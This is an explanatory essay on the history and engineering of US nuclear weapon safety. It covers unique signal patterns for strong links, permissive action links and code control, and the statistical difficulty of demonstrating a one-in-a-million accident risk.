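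An unbalanced pattern has no such protection. A fair coin would produce a particular pattern of 20 As and 4 Bs just as rarely, about 6 times in 100 million. But a circuit that produces A five times out of six would produce it about 2 times in 100,000, over 300 times as often. Spray and Cooper give a more extreme example of 23 As followed by one B, which a circuit that produces A 23 times out of 24 would match about once in 64 attempts.

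This also explains why designers ask for many small choices instead of one large one. Cooper compares one spin of a roulette wheel that has 16.8 million sectors, only one of them correct, with 24 spins of a wheel that has two sectors, A and B. If the first wheel happens to be weighted towards the correct sector, nothing limits how likely it is to stop there. Weighting the second wheel towards A helps on twelve of the spins and hurts on the other twelve, because the correct sequence has twelve of each letter.

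### When one event affects the next

The limit of 6 in 100 million depends on the events being independent, and in an accident they may not be. The pattern ABABAB, continued to 24 events, has twelve of each, but the swinging wire would produce it almost every time it started with A.

Designers therefore balance the pairs as well. A sequence of 24 events contains 23 neighbouring pairs, so they choose patterns in which three of the four possible pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) occur six times each and the other occurs five times. If each event is influenced only by the one before it, the chance of producing such a pattern is at most about 1.2 in 10 million, given that the first event is right. That is close to the chance of calling 23 fair coin tosses correctly.

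The same reasoning led designers to allow only two choices at each step. Cooper compares the four-event pattern ABCD, drawn from four letters, with a well-balanced eight-event pattern drawn from two. If the choices are independent and equally likely, either pattern has a one in 256 chance of occurring. But if each event can influence the next, a source might always follow A with B, B with C and C with D. It would then produce ABCD whenever it started with A, which might be one time in four. The same kind of influence raises the chance of the eight-event pattern only to one in 216.

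Balancing single events and pairs still lets through some bad patterns. ABBA repeated six times passes both tests, although any process that repeats every four events could produce it. Designers added rules based on their experience of how equipment fails. A pattern can't have more than four identical events in a row or contain long repeated or mirrored stretches, and its As and Bs must fall into groups of different sizes. Cooper gives an example that looks random and passes the balance tests, but differs at only one position from the output of a simple, widely used electronic circuit. He therefore wants experienced people to inspect the candidates, and lets them reject a pattern merely because it makes them uncomfortable. Of the 16.8 million possible patterns, only several dozen pass the initial screening.

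Even a good pattern can't resist every kind of dependence between events. Allan White, a NASA researcher, studied this problem in a chapter of *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report* (Cooper, Johnston and colleagues, 2003). He represented an accident as a Markov model, a system that moves among a set of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The system emits an A or a B each time it enters a state. With four states, it can produce AAABBB with probability 0.23, compared with about 0.016 for a fair coin. With one state for each event, arranged in the right order, it can produce any pattern with certainty.

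The choice of pattern still matters despite White's result, because an accident is much less likely to create an elaborate generator than a simple one. But the result means that any limit on the risk depends on how complicated an accident's behaviour can be, and White points out that a physical system's size need not correspond to the number of states in the model. In another chapter, Cooper considers a source that produces every event twice and so makes only 12 free choices. If the pattern consisted of doubled events, the chance of matching it would rise to one in 4,096. Designers can avoid doubled events, but Cooper argues that for any pattern, however carefully chosen, someone can construct a form of dependence that makes it easier to produce. He reproduced one of the patterns that weapons use by adding three regular oscillations.

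### Sending each event separately

Because the choice of pattern isn't enough, designers also control how the events travel to the weapon. Cooper explains this with an analogy he credits to Spray. Suppose the word "Albuquerque", received by telephone, is a critical command. A crossed line could deliver it by accident, because people say it on the telephone. If the sender instead has to make eleven calls and give one letter in each, an accidental command would require the lines to cross eleven times and supply the right letter each time.

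Spacing the events out can also make them less dependent on each other. White considers a two-state source that has a 90% chance of repeating its last event. If the strong link samples only every twentieth event, the chance that a sample repeats the previous one drops to about 51%, close to the 50% of a fair coin. Spacing works against influences that fade with time, but it gives less assurance against a steady oscillation, which can be as regular after twenty steps as after one.

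Spray and Cooper set three rules for the cables and computers between the operator and the weapon:

- They must carry each event individually.
- They must not store any knowledge of the correct pattern.
- They must treat every event alike, which rules out even counting them.

If a computer held the whole pattern, a single fault could release all 24 events in the right order. Even partial information about the pattern would be dangerous, because equipment that used it to filter out wrong events would prevent the strong link from locking up. To find such hidden information, Spray and Cooper suggest asking which equipment would need to change if the pattern changed.

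Under these rules, the cables and computers no longer have to behave predictably in a fire, so engineers can concentrate on the strong link and on the device where the operator enters the signal. The rules also reduce efficiency somewhat, which became a point of dispute in the 1980s as weapons moved to digital communication. A single message could carry all 24 events, and communications engineers were tempted to pack them together. In September 1989 three Sandia directors wrote that each event needed its own message.

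Crews can't practise with the real signal either, because a computer might store a copy and still have it when a live weapon is connected. Spray and Cooper recommend training with a simple repeating pattern that breaks the rules for a real signal.

### Why the risk is higher than one in 16.8 million

Even with this care, Cooper says that engineers cannot claim the risk from an accident is as low as (1/2)²⁴. One reason is dependence between events. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* calls a probability estimate "deceptive" because the answer depends on the other traffic on the same channel, and analysts often neglect dependence.

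Another reason is that, even without producing the signal, an accident might damage the strong link mechanically or let current flow around it. The total risk includes these possibilities, so it must be higher than the risk from the signal alone. Cooper also objects that a probability is an average, and that a particular accident may be much worse than the average.

For illustration, he puts the chance of accidentally producing a modern pattern between 1.2 in 10 million and 2.5 in 100,000, a range that spans a factor of about 200. The lower figure is the limit for sources in which each event depends only on the one before. He gets the upper figure by reducing the exponent by a third, a rule of thumb based on his earlier work on other forms of dependence. He warns readers not to treat such numbers as accurate in any absolute sense.

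The pattern is long enough to allow for this uncertainty. Each of the two subsystems must fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, and ten events would meet that requirement if each were as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. The other 14 of the 24 events are a margin for dependence, undiscovered weaknesses in the pattern and hardware problems. Even Cooper's upper figure is 40 times better than the requirement. Spray and Cooper admit that they chose 24 partly by engineering judgement, which seems reasonable because nobody can calculate how large the margin needs to be.

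More checks don't necessarily make a weapon safer. Cooper describes a scheme, typical of three that military contractors proposed, in which software had to pass 429 tests before it would send the signal on. Its designers treated the tests as independent and calculated the chance of passing them all by accident as 2⁻⁴²⁹. But every test reported its result through the same bit in the computer, so if that bit stuck in the "passed" position, the software would pass all 429 at once.

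### Keeping the pattern out of the weapon system

A correct signal is evidence of intent only if the equipment could not have produced it on its own. Spray and Cooper therefore want the signal's pattern kept physically separate from the weapon system until someone means to use the weapon. The pattern might be on a plug-in memory key, a tape cassette or a printed bar code, which the operator inserts into a reader. After that, the subsystem no longer protects against accidents. The separation has to be visually obvious, and the design should prevent anyone from entering the signal by leaning on the console.

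Few people could reliably type 24 As and Bs on a keyboard under pressure, so some designers offered a short code that a computer expanded into the full pattern. The computer then had to contain much of the information that was supposed to come from the operator. In one case that Cooper analyses, the operator pressed five number keys and software turned them into 48 events for two strong links. Cooper worked through the program and found that it mattered only whether each number was odd or even, so one in 32 of the possible entries would have produced the signals for both links. The designers had not intended this, and they missed it because their software was so complex.

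### Sensing a real flight

Arming a missile warhead requires evidence of launch as well as a signal of human intent. The warhead's environmental sensing device allows arming only after it detects strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as the warhead meets the atmosphere. A warhead burning in a truck or lying in a damaged silo would not normally experience these conditions, even if someone had already entered the intent signal.

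The same device hinders a thief. Someone who steals a warhead without its missile has no ordinary way to give it the flight that the sensor requires. This protection is weaker than the protection against accidents, because a thief can find out which conditions the device responds to and plan accordingly. It offers no protection if the thief also controls the missile.

An accident can produce the same conditions as intended use. An unintended launch, for example, produces a real flight. Spray and Cooper therefore treat the signal that launches or releases a weapon as critical to safety, along with the sensors. Sensing several conditions instead of one helps less than it might seem to. Designers have used the pull of a lanyard, the activation of a battery, the unfolding of wings and the firing of a motor, but Cooper observes that these often follow one another in a fixed order. An accident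 that causes the first may set off the rest, so the conditions may not be independent evidence of intended use.

The early trajectory subsystems relied entirely on such inputs. Cooper concludes that signals produced without human intent are difficult to distinguish from those of an accident. In the late 1970s, designers began combining the operator's signal with the flight signal, event by event, to operate the trajectory strong link, so a fall alone could no longer operate it. But they had only one intent signal, and using it for both strong links made the two subsystems less independent. This weakened the case for multiplying their failure probabilities to reach one in a million.

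Sandia's preferred solution was "double intent", in which a person supplies two unrelated signals, one for each strong link. A form of it first appeared in the Pershing II missile. Flight conditions can still contribute to the second signal, so the design benefits from sensing them without relying on that alone.

Combining signals has its own drawback, because over eight million pairs of input patterns would produce any one correct result. Cooper and colleagues examined all the pairs for each of the seven patterns then in use, to see whether two easily generated patterns could combine into a correct one. They found no significant risk by the measures they tried.

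### A pattern that anyone may know

The pattern of a unique signal is usually fixed and unclassified. Sandia has published several patterns in full, and different weapon designs often share the same one. Publishing a pattern does not make a weapon less safe, because a fire or a short circuit behaves the same way whether or not the pattern is public.

Changing the pattern regularly, as people change passwords, could make a weapon less safe. Each pattern has to pass a long series of tests, and the two strong links in one weapon need patterns with no long stretches in common, so that producing one does not make the other more likely. Cooper estimates that fewer than two dozen patterns can meet all these conditions. That is plenty for a safety mechanism but would be very few for passwords.

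The calculations in this section therefore do not apply to a person who knows the pattern and can send it to the strong link. Keeping that person out requires a secret code. Spray and Cooper make the same distinction about the seal wires and warning features on the operator's console, which they intend for the "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

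## How do permissive action links stop an unauthorized person?

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch without the right secret code.

At first the United States had no such locks and instead controlled who held the bombs. In 1948, when the armed forces wanted custody of them, President Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that anyone who held a bomb at that time could detonate it, so Truman left the bombs with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

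By 1960 the armed forces held most of the weapons, and many were in Europe. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a computer-security researcher's reconstruction from open sources, attributes the European deployment to US fear of a massive Soviet armoured invasion. The United States could not keep enough troops in Europe to stop one, so it turned to nuclear weapons, some of them assigned to allied forces.

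### A sentry on the tarmac

In December 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear affairs for Congress, toured the European bases. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, went along as scientific adviser. At one airfield, in Germany by most accounts, they found an aircraft loaded with fully operational nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

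Agnew already knew of a device that might do better, because two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had briefed him on their safety work earlier that year. According to Stevens, one of their problems was the demolition charge, which soldiers put in place by hand. Such a charge never flies, so an environmental sensing device has no flight to detect. Their colleague Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The engineers meant the pulses to replace the signal from flight and were not thinking of cryptography. After the tour, Agnew realised that the same switch could also control who was able to use a weapon.

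Sandia called the device a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive". Stevens considers this change a subtle but critical sign of the argument between civilians and officers.

President Kennedy took up the matter within three months of entering office. The *NSAM List*, an index of presidential security directives, has an entry of 6 April 1961 on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. On 31 August, during the Berlin crisis, he asked for urgent measures to strengthen control. A preliminary reply, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, relayed a finding that existing safeguards against accident and seizure were adequate for at least some of the weapons. Three high-level committees studied the problem that year. Some of their reports recommended no new hardware, because the members thought guards and procedures were enough.

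### Kennedy's order

Kennedy decided otherwise on 6 June 1962, when he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160. The order and the advice behind it survive in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had listed four things that a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a single mentally disturbed person;
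2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. making sure that a group or a foreign power that seized a weapon could not use it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already partly achieved the first aim. The fourth could not be achieved until someone developed a weapon that would destroy itself when a thief tried to get past the lock. He looked at what the available hardware could do and how quickly the laboratories could install it, without choosing among the aims.

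The cheapest of Kennedy's five options covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would have cost about $3 million and taken until June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest option, which covered every weapon in the NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. It was expected to cost about $23 million and be completed in August 1964. In March 1963, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* placed the work among the government's most urgent projects.

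Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could keep the codes at any level they liked. If necessary, the American custodian beside the weapon could have the combination. The weapon would then be as ready for use as it had been without a lock, but no better protected against that custodian. A PAL's protection therefore depends on who has the code as well as on the quality of the lock.

### From three digits to twelve

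The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Electromechanical locks with four-digit codes followed, first for missiles and then for bombs. Crews had to open the first electromechanical locks on the ground with a portable controller. Later models let crews check a code, change it or relock the weapon, and on some aircraft they could do this from the cockpit. Codes grew to six digits and eventually to twelve.

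Designers limited the number of tries because even a long code is of limited use if a thief can keep guessing. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. If a lock allowed only ten tries, for example, the chance of guessing a six-digit code would be one in 100,000, and for a twelve-digit code it would be one in 100 billion.

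A modern strong link locks up after one wrong event, but a PAL has to allow more than one try because a tired soldier may press the wrong key. Limiting the number of tries also lets someone who only wants to disable a weapon do so by entering wrong codes on purpose. The designers accepted this because a disabled weapon in the wrong hands is much less dangerous than a working one.

PAL codes also need to change from time to time, so that leaked codes and codes known to people who have left their posts stop working. In later models, each weapon accepts several codes, so commanders can unlock a chosen group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked. Other codes disable the weapon, or give a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking it. By 2004, all American PALs worked with a common code management system, which made recoding faster.

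Designers also had to consider the people entitled to handle the codes. One answer was split knowledge, in which two people each learn half of a combination. Splitting a short code gives limited protection, because a person with half of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities left and would succeed one time in a hundred if allowed ten tries. With half of a twelve-digit code and the same ten tries, the chance drops to one in 100,000, so splitting works best when the code is long and the tries are few.

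The two-person rule requires two people to act together, whether or not either of them knows a secret. A Minuteman launch crew has two officers, who must turn their keys at the same time. Knight-Boyle describes a further layer, in which five such crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles and launching them takes "votes" from two crews. One crew therefore can't launch the missiles alone, but two can do so even if the other three refuse the order.

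The number of votes required is a compromise between "always" and "never". If a launch needed four votes out of five, a conspiracy would be harder to organise, but an enemy who destroyed two launch centres could block a proper order. The rule also assumes that two people will not go wrong for the same reason, but two officers who receive the same false message might.

### The code and the order

The card that presidents carry, nicknamed the "biscuit", only proves who they are. They do not carry the codes that unlock the weapons. President Carter is rumoured to have sent his card to the dry cleaner's in a suit. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. Someone who found the card might have tried to impersonate the president, but could not have used it to arm a bomb.

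According to Knight-Boyle, the president uses the card to confirm his identity to a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon, and chooses a plan of attack. The centre turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the plan, the launch time, authentication codes that show the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare it with the authentication codes before they use the unlock codes.

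People use an authentication code to check that an order is genuine and an unlock code to make the weapon operable. Because the codes are separate, commanders can unlock weapons early without authorising anyone to use them. When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, for example, ground crews unlocked the bombs before take-off, but a separate coded switch on the aircraft prevented the flight crew from using them until an authorisation code arrived.

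*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) says that crews unlock the PAL on a missile warhead before fitting the warhead to the missile. The PAL therefore protects the warhead in storage and transit. Once the warhead is in a silo or submarine, the barriers to unauthorized use are the launch codes, the keys and the crew.

Unlocking early can conflict with safety, because a safety switch should close as late as possible. Stevens gives the example of a bomb carried by F-4 fighters on NATO alert. The ageing aircraft could not send the bomb's unique signal in flight. He wanted the loading crew to enter the signal at the same time as the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as practicable. The Air Force preferred to take the strong link that the signal operates out of action when it loaded the bomb. The aircraft then stood on alert with only one of the two safety features working,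 even though the PAL was still locked.

### Making the weapon useless to a thief

A thief can try to find the code or bypass the lock. Someone with enough time and tools can defeat any lock, and a thief who has stolen a weapon may have plenty of both. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, the second US laboratory for designing nuclear explosives, stopped looking for an indestructible lock and set out to build a weapon that would become permanently unusable if anyone tampered with the lock.

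The idea met resistance even among weapon engineers. In 1961 Stevens, who was coordinating a joint safety statement by the three laboratories, tried to remove Livermore's section on the subject. Marvin Gustavson, who ran the research, replied that he had already toned the section down as far as he would, and that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if it were cut further. A sentence recommending research on tamper-resistant weapons stayed in. Wiesner recommended the same research to Kennedy, and in mid-1963 the Atomic Energy Commission transferred the work to Sandia. By 1964 the developers had shown that the approach would work.

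It resembles a weak link, since both protect by breaking something the weapon needs. But a human opponent, unlike a fire, can look for a way to interfere that the designers did not foresee, so engineers can't rely on a known melting point.

Sandia had engineers attack their colleagues' designs, a practice it called "blackhatting". The work had no performance specification, because nobody had defined the threats or decided how a weapon should respond to them. From 1963 to 1965, Sandia also hired two outside organisations, the Stanford Research Institute and a small local company, to bring in people who did not think like weapon designers.

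In an earlier trial, the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking service, spent about two weeks trying to discover the code of a prototype lock and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the lock's inventor, then succeeded. Stevens concluded that an attacker's deep knowledge of the technology might matter more than their independence from the designers. One trial cannot establish that as a rule, but it shows that a failed attack by capable outsiders is weak evidence of a lock's strength.

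The developers finished their design in 1965 but had to wait for a weapon project that wanted it, and later PALs incorporated it. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables such a weapon until the factory rebuilds it. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one without the code. Outsiders can't check this because the designs and test results are secret. Bellovin, who has never had a security clearance, judges from published material that the early locks were difficult but possible to bypass, and that the newest type appears to prevent bypassing. In 1976, Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress more modestly that the locks were meant to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

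Disabling a weapon from within also offered an alternative to destroying it. From the early 1960s, troops in danger of being overrun were supposed to blow up their nuclear weapons with attached explosive charges, or burn them as a last resort. Stevens watched the drills at sites across Europe and admired the soldiers' efficiency. He knew little then about how such explosions spread plutonium, and was later astonished at how much damage the soldiers would have caused around the site if they had actually destroyed all the weapons.

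### Resistance, delay and eight zeros

Many officers disliked the locks because they feared that a lock might jam or that the code might not arrive in a war. Wiesner replied that the mechanism was simple and would not make the weapon less reliable. He conceded that a weapon would not work without its code, but called this a problem of communication and management. Trouble with the early batteries and chargers in Europe weakened his case, and Sandia sent two engineers to work with the troops on repairs and procedures.

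The order also hurt the pride of some officers. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals considered Kennedy too young and too liberal, and thought his order showed that he distrusted them. He argues that they misread it, because the order came from worries about host countries and about Soviet forces overrunning the bases. He is right about its origins, but Wiesner's list did include unauthorised use by American forces. Stevens found that some officers still resented the locks decades later, believing that civilians had forced unnecessary hardware on them.

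Installation was slow despite the crash programme. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs, and that some local commanders wanted those weapons. Fitting the rest took about two more years. In 1981, according to Bellovin, half the locks were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as an interim measure.

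The best-known dispute concerns Minuteman, a silo-based American missile. Kennedy's order did not cover it, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until engineers had reported whether a lock was feasible. Minuteman eventually got coded locks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, said that the Strategic Air Command had set the code to 00000000. According to IFLScience, he explained that the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about any delay to an authorised one.

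When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Pentagon replied that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair stood by his account and cited an unclassified technical manual that instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions".

The manual may mean that zeros were the code, or only that crews left the switches at zero until a real code arrived, much as people scramble a padlock after closing it. The denial covers only what crews had used to enable a missile, not what would have worked. Blair knew the job firsthand, and Bellovin writes that real codes were introduced after Blair complained to Congress, but he may be repeating Blair's own account. The start date is doubtful. Nextgov gives the period as 1962 to 1977, but in August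 1963 the Pentagon had not yet decided whether Minuteman should have a lock.

If Blair was right, every launch crew knew the code during those years, so the locks could not restrain the crews. Bellovin explains that the codes on missiles in the United States were a precaution against those crews, because senior officers had access to the codes anyway.

### Relying on people instead

The US Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles because a submarine at sea is hard to capture and has no foreign troops aboard, and a code might not reach it in a war. It relied on procedures that involved several keys and much of the crew. Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded control device to the Trident missile system, submarine crews could still technically launch after losing contact with their commanders.

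In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union, which declined. The Soviets preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase Bellovin quotes, and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. They later adopted electronic controls. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had a large nuclear arsenal on its territory but could not operate it because Russia controlled the codes.

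Sharing the locks with other countries has proved difficult. China asked for help in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it thought sharing the technology would reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistan worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons.

### People who have the codes

A lock does not restrain someone who has the code or can order its release. In the United States, that person is the president. Knight-Boyle reported in September 2025 that the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's approval, even if every adviser objects, and that the unlock codes go out with the order. A 2023 poll she cites found that 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with this arrangement. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that a president starting a nuclear war on a whim was about the least likely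 case imaginable. An unprompted order would still have to pass through a command centre, where staff would not be under the time pressure of an incoming attack. That may well be a restraint, but it depends on officers and lawyers rather than on the locks.

Presidents have also shared their authority. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons after a major attack if they could not reach him. Kennedy left the instructions in place when he ordered the locks, and Johnson narrowed them in 1968. The last formal authority of this kind appears to have ended in 1992. A commander with advance authority still can't use locked weapons without the codes, so a government that grants it has to make the codes accessible too, giving up the central control that the locks make possible.

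Control may also loosen sharply once a war has begun. Blair and colleagues consider a president who orders a small nuclear strike, fears losing contact soon afterwards, and so might release a universal unlock code to let commanders respond to whatever came next. Every launch crew and command post would then have what it needed to fire all its weapons. The president could not quickly revoke the code, because changing codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port. The scenario is hypothetical, and the president could limit the danger by releasing codes only for particular missiles. Still, any shared secret has this weakness, since its recipients cannot be made to forget it.

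Bellovin writes that the generals eventually accepted the locks because they could put locked weapons closer to the front, with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. A safeguard that makes each weapon harder to misuse can therefore lead to more weapons in exposed places.

Suppose a lock makes each weapon ten times less likely to be misused, and commanders respond by moving three times as many weapons forward. The total risk of misuse still falls to three-tenths of what it was. But the lock doesn't prevent crashes or fires, so the risk of an accident roughly triples.

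It is hard to say how much the locks contributed to the dispersal of American weapons. They cannot have started it, because the weapons were already spreading through Europe before the first PAL. There was also a safety argument for dispersal, because scattered weapons are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which puts their owners under less pressure to use them early. The tradeoff is worst when weapons are moved forward without adequate locks, as Schlesinger discovered in 1974.

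## How can anyone show that the risk is one in a million?

Engineers have an agreed safety figure for accidents, but none for how well a lock must resist a thief. Under the Walske criteria, the probability of a nuclear detonation must stay below one in a million for each accident a weapon goes through. Checking that a real weapon meets this limit is very hard.

### Three million fires

Suppose engineers put copies of a safeguard through *n* test fires and none of them fails. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers can then ask how large *p* could be before the clean run became surprising. By convention, they take the value at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

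(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty tests without a failure therefore support only the claim that the rate is below about one in ten. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such tests, and one in a million takes about three million.

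These tests destroy the hardware. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen et al., 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. Testing enough complete warheads to show a risk of one in a thousand would use up four-fifths of them, and the result would apply only to the kind of fire used in the tests.

Accepting less confidence reduces the number of tests needed. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure give 50% confidence that the failure rate under one particular set of conditions is at most one in a thousand. That is a weak standard, because a safeguard with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would still pass all 700 tests about half the time. Even by this standard, showing a rate of one in a million would take almost 700,000 tests. Wolfgang estimates that "tens or hundreds of thousands" of parts would be needed. The low end of that range is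 too low, but he is right that the factories would never make that many.

Donnell concludes that engineers cannot make a weapon safe by testing it. They lack facilities to reproduce some accidents, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident.

### Two safeguards of one in a thousand

Designers avoid the three million tests by using two safeguards in series, each of which fails no more than once in a thousand accidents. The Walske criteria don't require this. According to Wolfgang, engineers do it because a single safeguard that fails no more than once in a million accidents would be much harder and more expensive to build, and almost impossible to verify.

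The probability that both safeguards fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, defines two failures as independent if the first does not change the probability of the second. If the failures are independent and each has a probability of 1/1,000, the probability that both safeguards fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

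Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of material, that defeats both. In a million accidents, the first safeguard fails 1,000 times. In 100 of those accidents, the shared cause defeats the second safeguard too. In the other 900, the second fails by itself about once. The two safeguards therefore fail together about 101 times, or roughly once in 10,000 accidents, which is about a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would defeat all three.

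If even one in a thousand of the first safeguard's failures has a cause that also disables the second, the joint risk doubles to two in a million. To show by testing that shared causes are no more common than that, engineers would have to see the first safeguard fail about 3,000 times without the second failing too. At one failure per thousand trials, that takes three million trials, about as many as they would need to test the one-in-a-million claim directly.

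Designers therefore have to use what they know about how each safeguard fails to argue that the safeguards are independent. Brewer suggests making the safeguards from different materials, operating them with different kinds of energy, placing them apart, and having different teams design them. Separate reviewers then look for connections that the designers missed. He also wants the parts that operate each strong link to be independent of the parts that block current, so that a broken mechanism does not let current through.

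Some shared causes of failure are unavoidable. A long fire may defeat both strong links, which is why the weapon also has a weak link. The weak link has to sit close to the strong links so that it is exposed to the same heat, so keeping safeguards apart is not always the right policy.

Weaver warns that true independence is harder to achieve as designs become more complex. Brewer adds that people are tempted to rely on independence without a sufficient technical basis, and are poor at imagining all the ways things can fail.

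### Asserted, challenged, concluded

Brewer says that a test programme cannot prove that a weapon meets the Walske limits. Designers instead assert that it does, based on physical principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement, and assessors challenge the assertion. The process ends with a formal statement that the weapon is fit for release to the Defense Department, sometimes with stated exceptions.

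Physical principles allow engineers to learn more from fewer tests. Measuring the temperature at which a part fails shows how much margin there is, so it gives more information than counting passes and failures. In Donnell's illustration, the failure temperatures of the weak link and the strong link are 800°F apart. Suppose a few dozen tests found a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10°F for the weak link and 50°F for the strong link. The gap would be more than fifteen times the combined spread, so ordinary variation between parts could hardly close it. But the gap could close if the weak link were made of the wrong alloy or a fire heated only one side of the weapon, and tests that heat correctly made parts evenly cannot measure either risk.

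Careful manufacture reduces the chance of a wrong alloy. Donnell describes how engineers use fault trees to find the features whose failure could compromise safety, either alone or occasionally in combination with one other fault. These features get a special designation, after which the factory verifies their materials and processes more strictly and design changes need closer review. This is a more modest use of fault trees than calculating the chance of an accidental detonation, because analysts can learn which parts matter without trusting a final probability.

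Testing how a finished part would behave in a severe accident usually destroys it, so the laboratories keep testing samples from the stockpile as the weapons age. Sampling can find widespread defects but often misses rare ones. By the 3/*n* rule, even if thirty samples are all sound, almost one weapon in ten could still be defective.

The assessors are supposed to catch what the designers overlooked. Sandia's safety department, which dates from 1968, has its own funding and direct access to the laboratory's executives. It can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety from design to dismantlement. Brewer favours separating assessors from designers because people find it easier to criticise a design that is not "my baby", especially if the project does not control their budget or performance appraisals. He also recommends that assessors be tactful and thick-skinned.

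Designers and assessors at the same laboratory can make the same mistakes even if they are funded separately, because they may have learned from the same colleagues and may use the same computer models. An error in those models would affect both groups' work, which makes it a common-cause failure of the review.

### The Drell panel

In 1990 the armed services committees of Congress asked three outside physicists to review the safety of the arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, and the other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley. The House Armed Services Committee published their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, that December.

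Supercomputers had become at least a hundred times faster since the 1970s, and in the previous three years designers had begun to calculate in three dimensions how an accident might set off a warhead. The new calculations showed that some warheads were more likely to detonate unintentionally than previously thought, so the panel called the earlier two-dimensional models inadequate and sometimes misleading.

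Using an unsound model is a different kind of error from getting a failure rate slightly wrong. Suppose analysts calculate a risk of one in a million and are 99% sure their model is sound. If the risk would be one in a thousand when the model is wrong, their overall estimate should be about eleven in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance of a bad model, and more precise calculations with the same model would not reduce it.

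The panel concluded that it was "physically impossible" to confirm figures like one in a million for all contingencies, but still found such calculations useful for comparing designs and identifying the largest risks. It saw "nothing magic" in the figures themselves, and thought it most important for engineers to be confident that they had achieved them.

The government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells after safety warnings, but it was much slower to act on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. The missile's warhead lacked modern safety features, and people had repeatedly raised concerns about it since 1974. A fire might start aboard a bomber during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft might crash into the loaded bombers near the runway. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when the Secretary of Defense withdrew it after the concerns became public.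 The panel objected to keeping such weapons in reserve because crews would bring them out in a crisis, under great stress.

Other risks came from deliberate choices. In 1983 officials gave the W88 warhead of the Trident II submarine missile a conventional explosive, even though a type much less likely to detonate in an accident was available. The safer explosive is heavier for the same energy, so using it would have meant smaller yields, about a tenth less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety advantage minor because the missiles were isolated from the public. By 1990 the panel saw more uncertainty about accidents during loading and asked the government to consider a redesign.

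The panel also found conflicts of interest in the review process. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two existing groups concerned with its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee that included two-star officers, so pressing an unwelcome point could damage his career.

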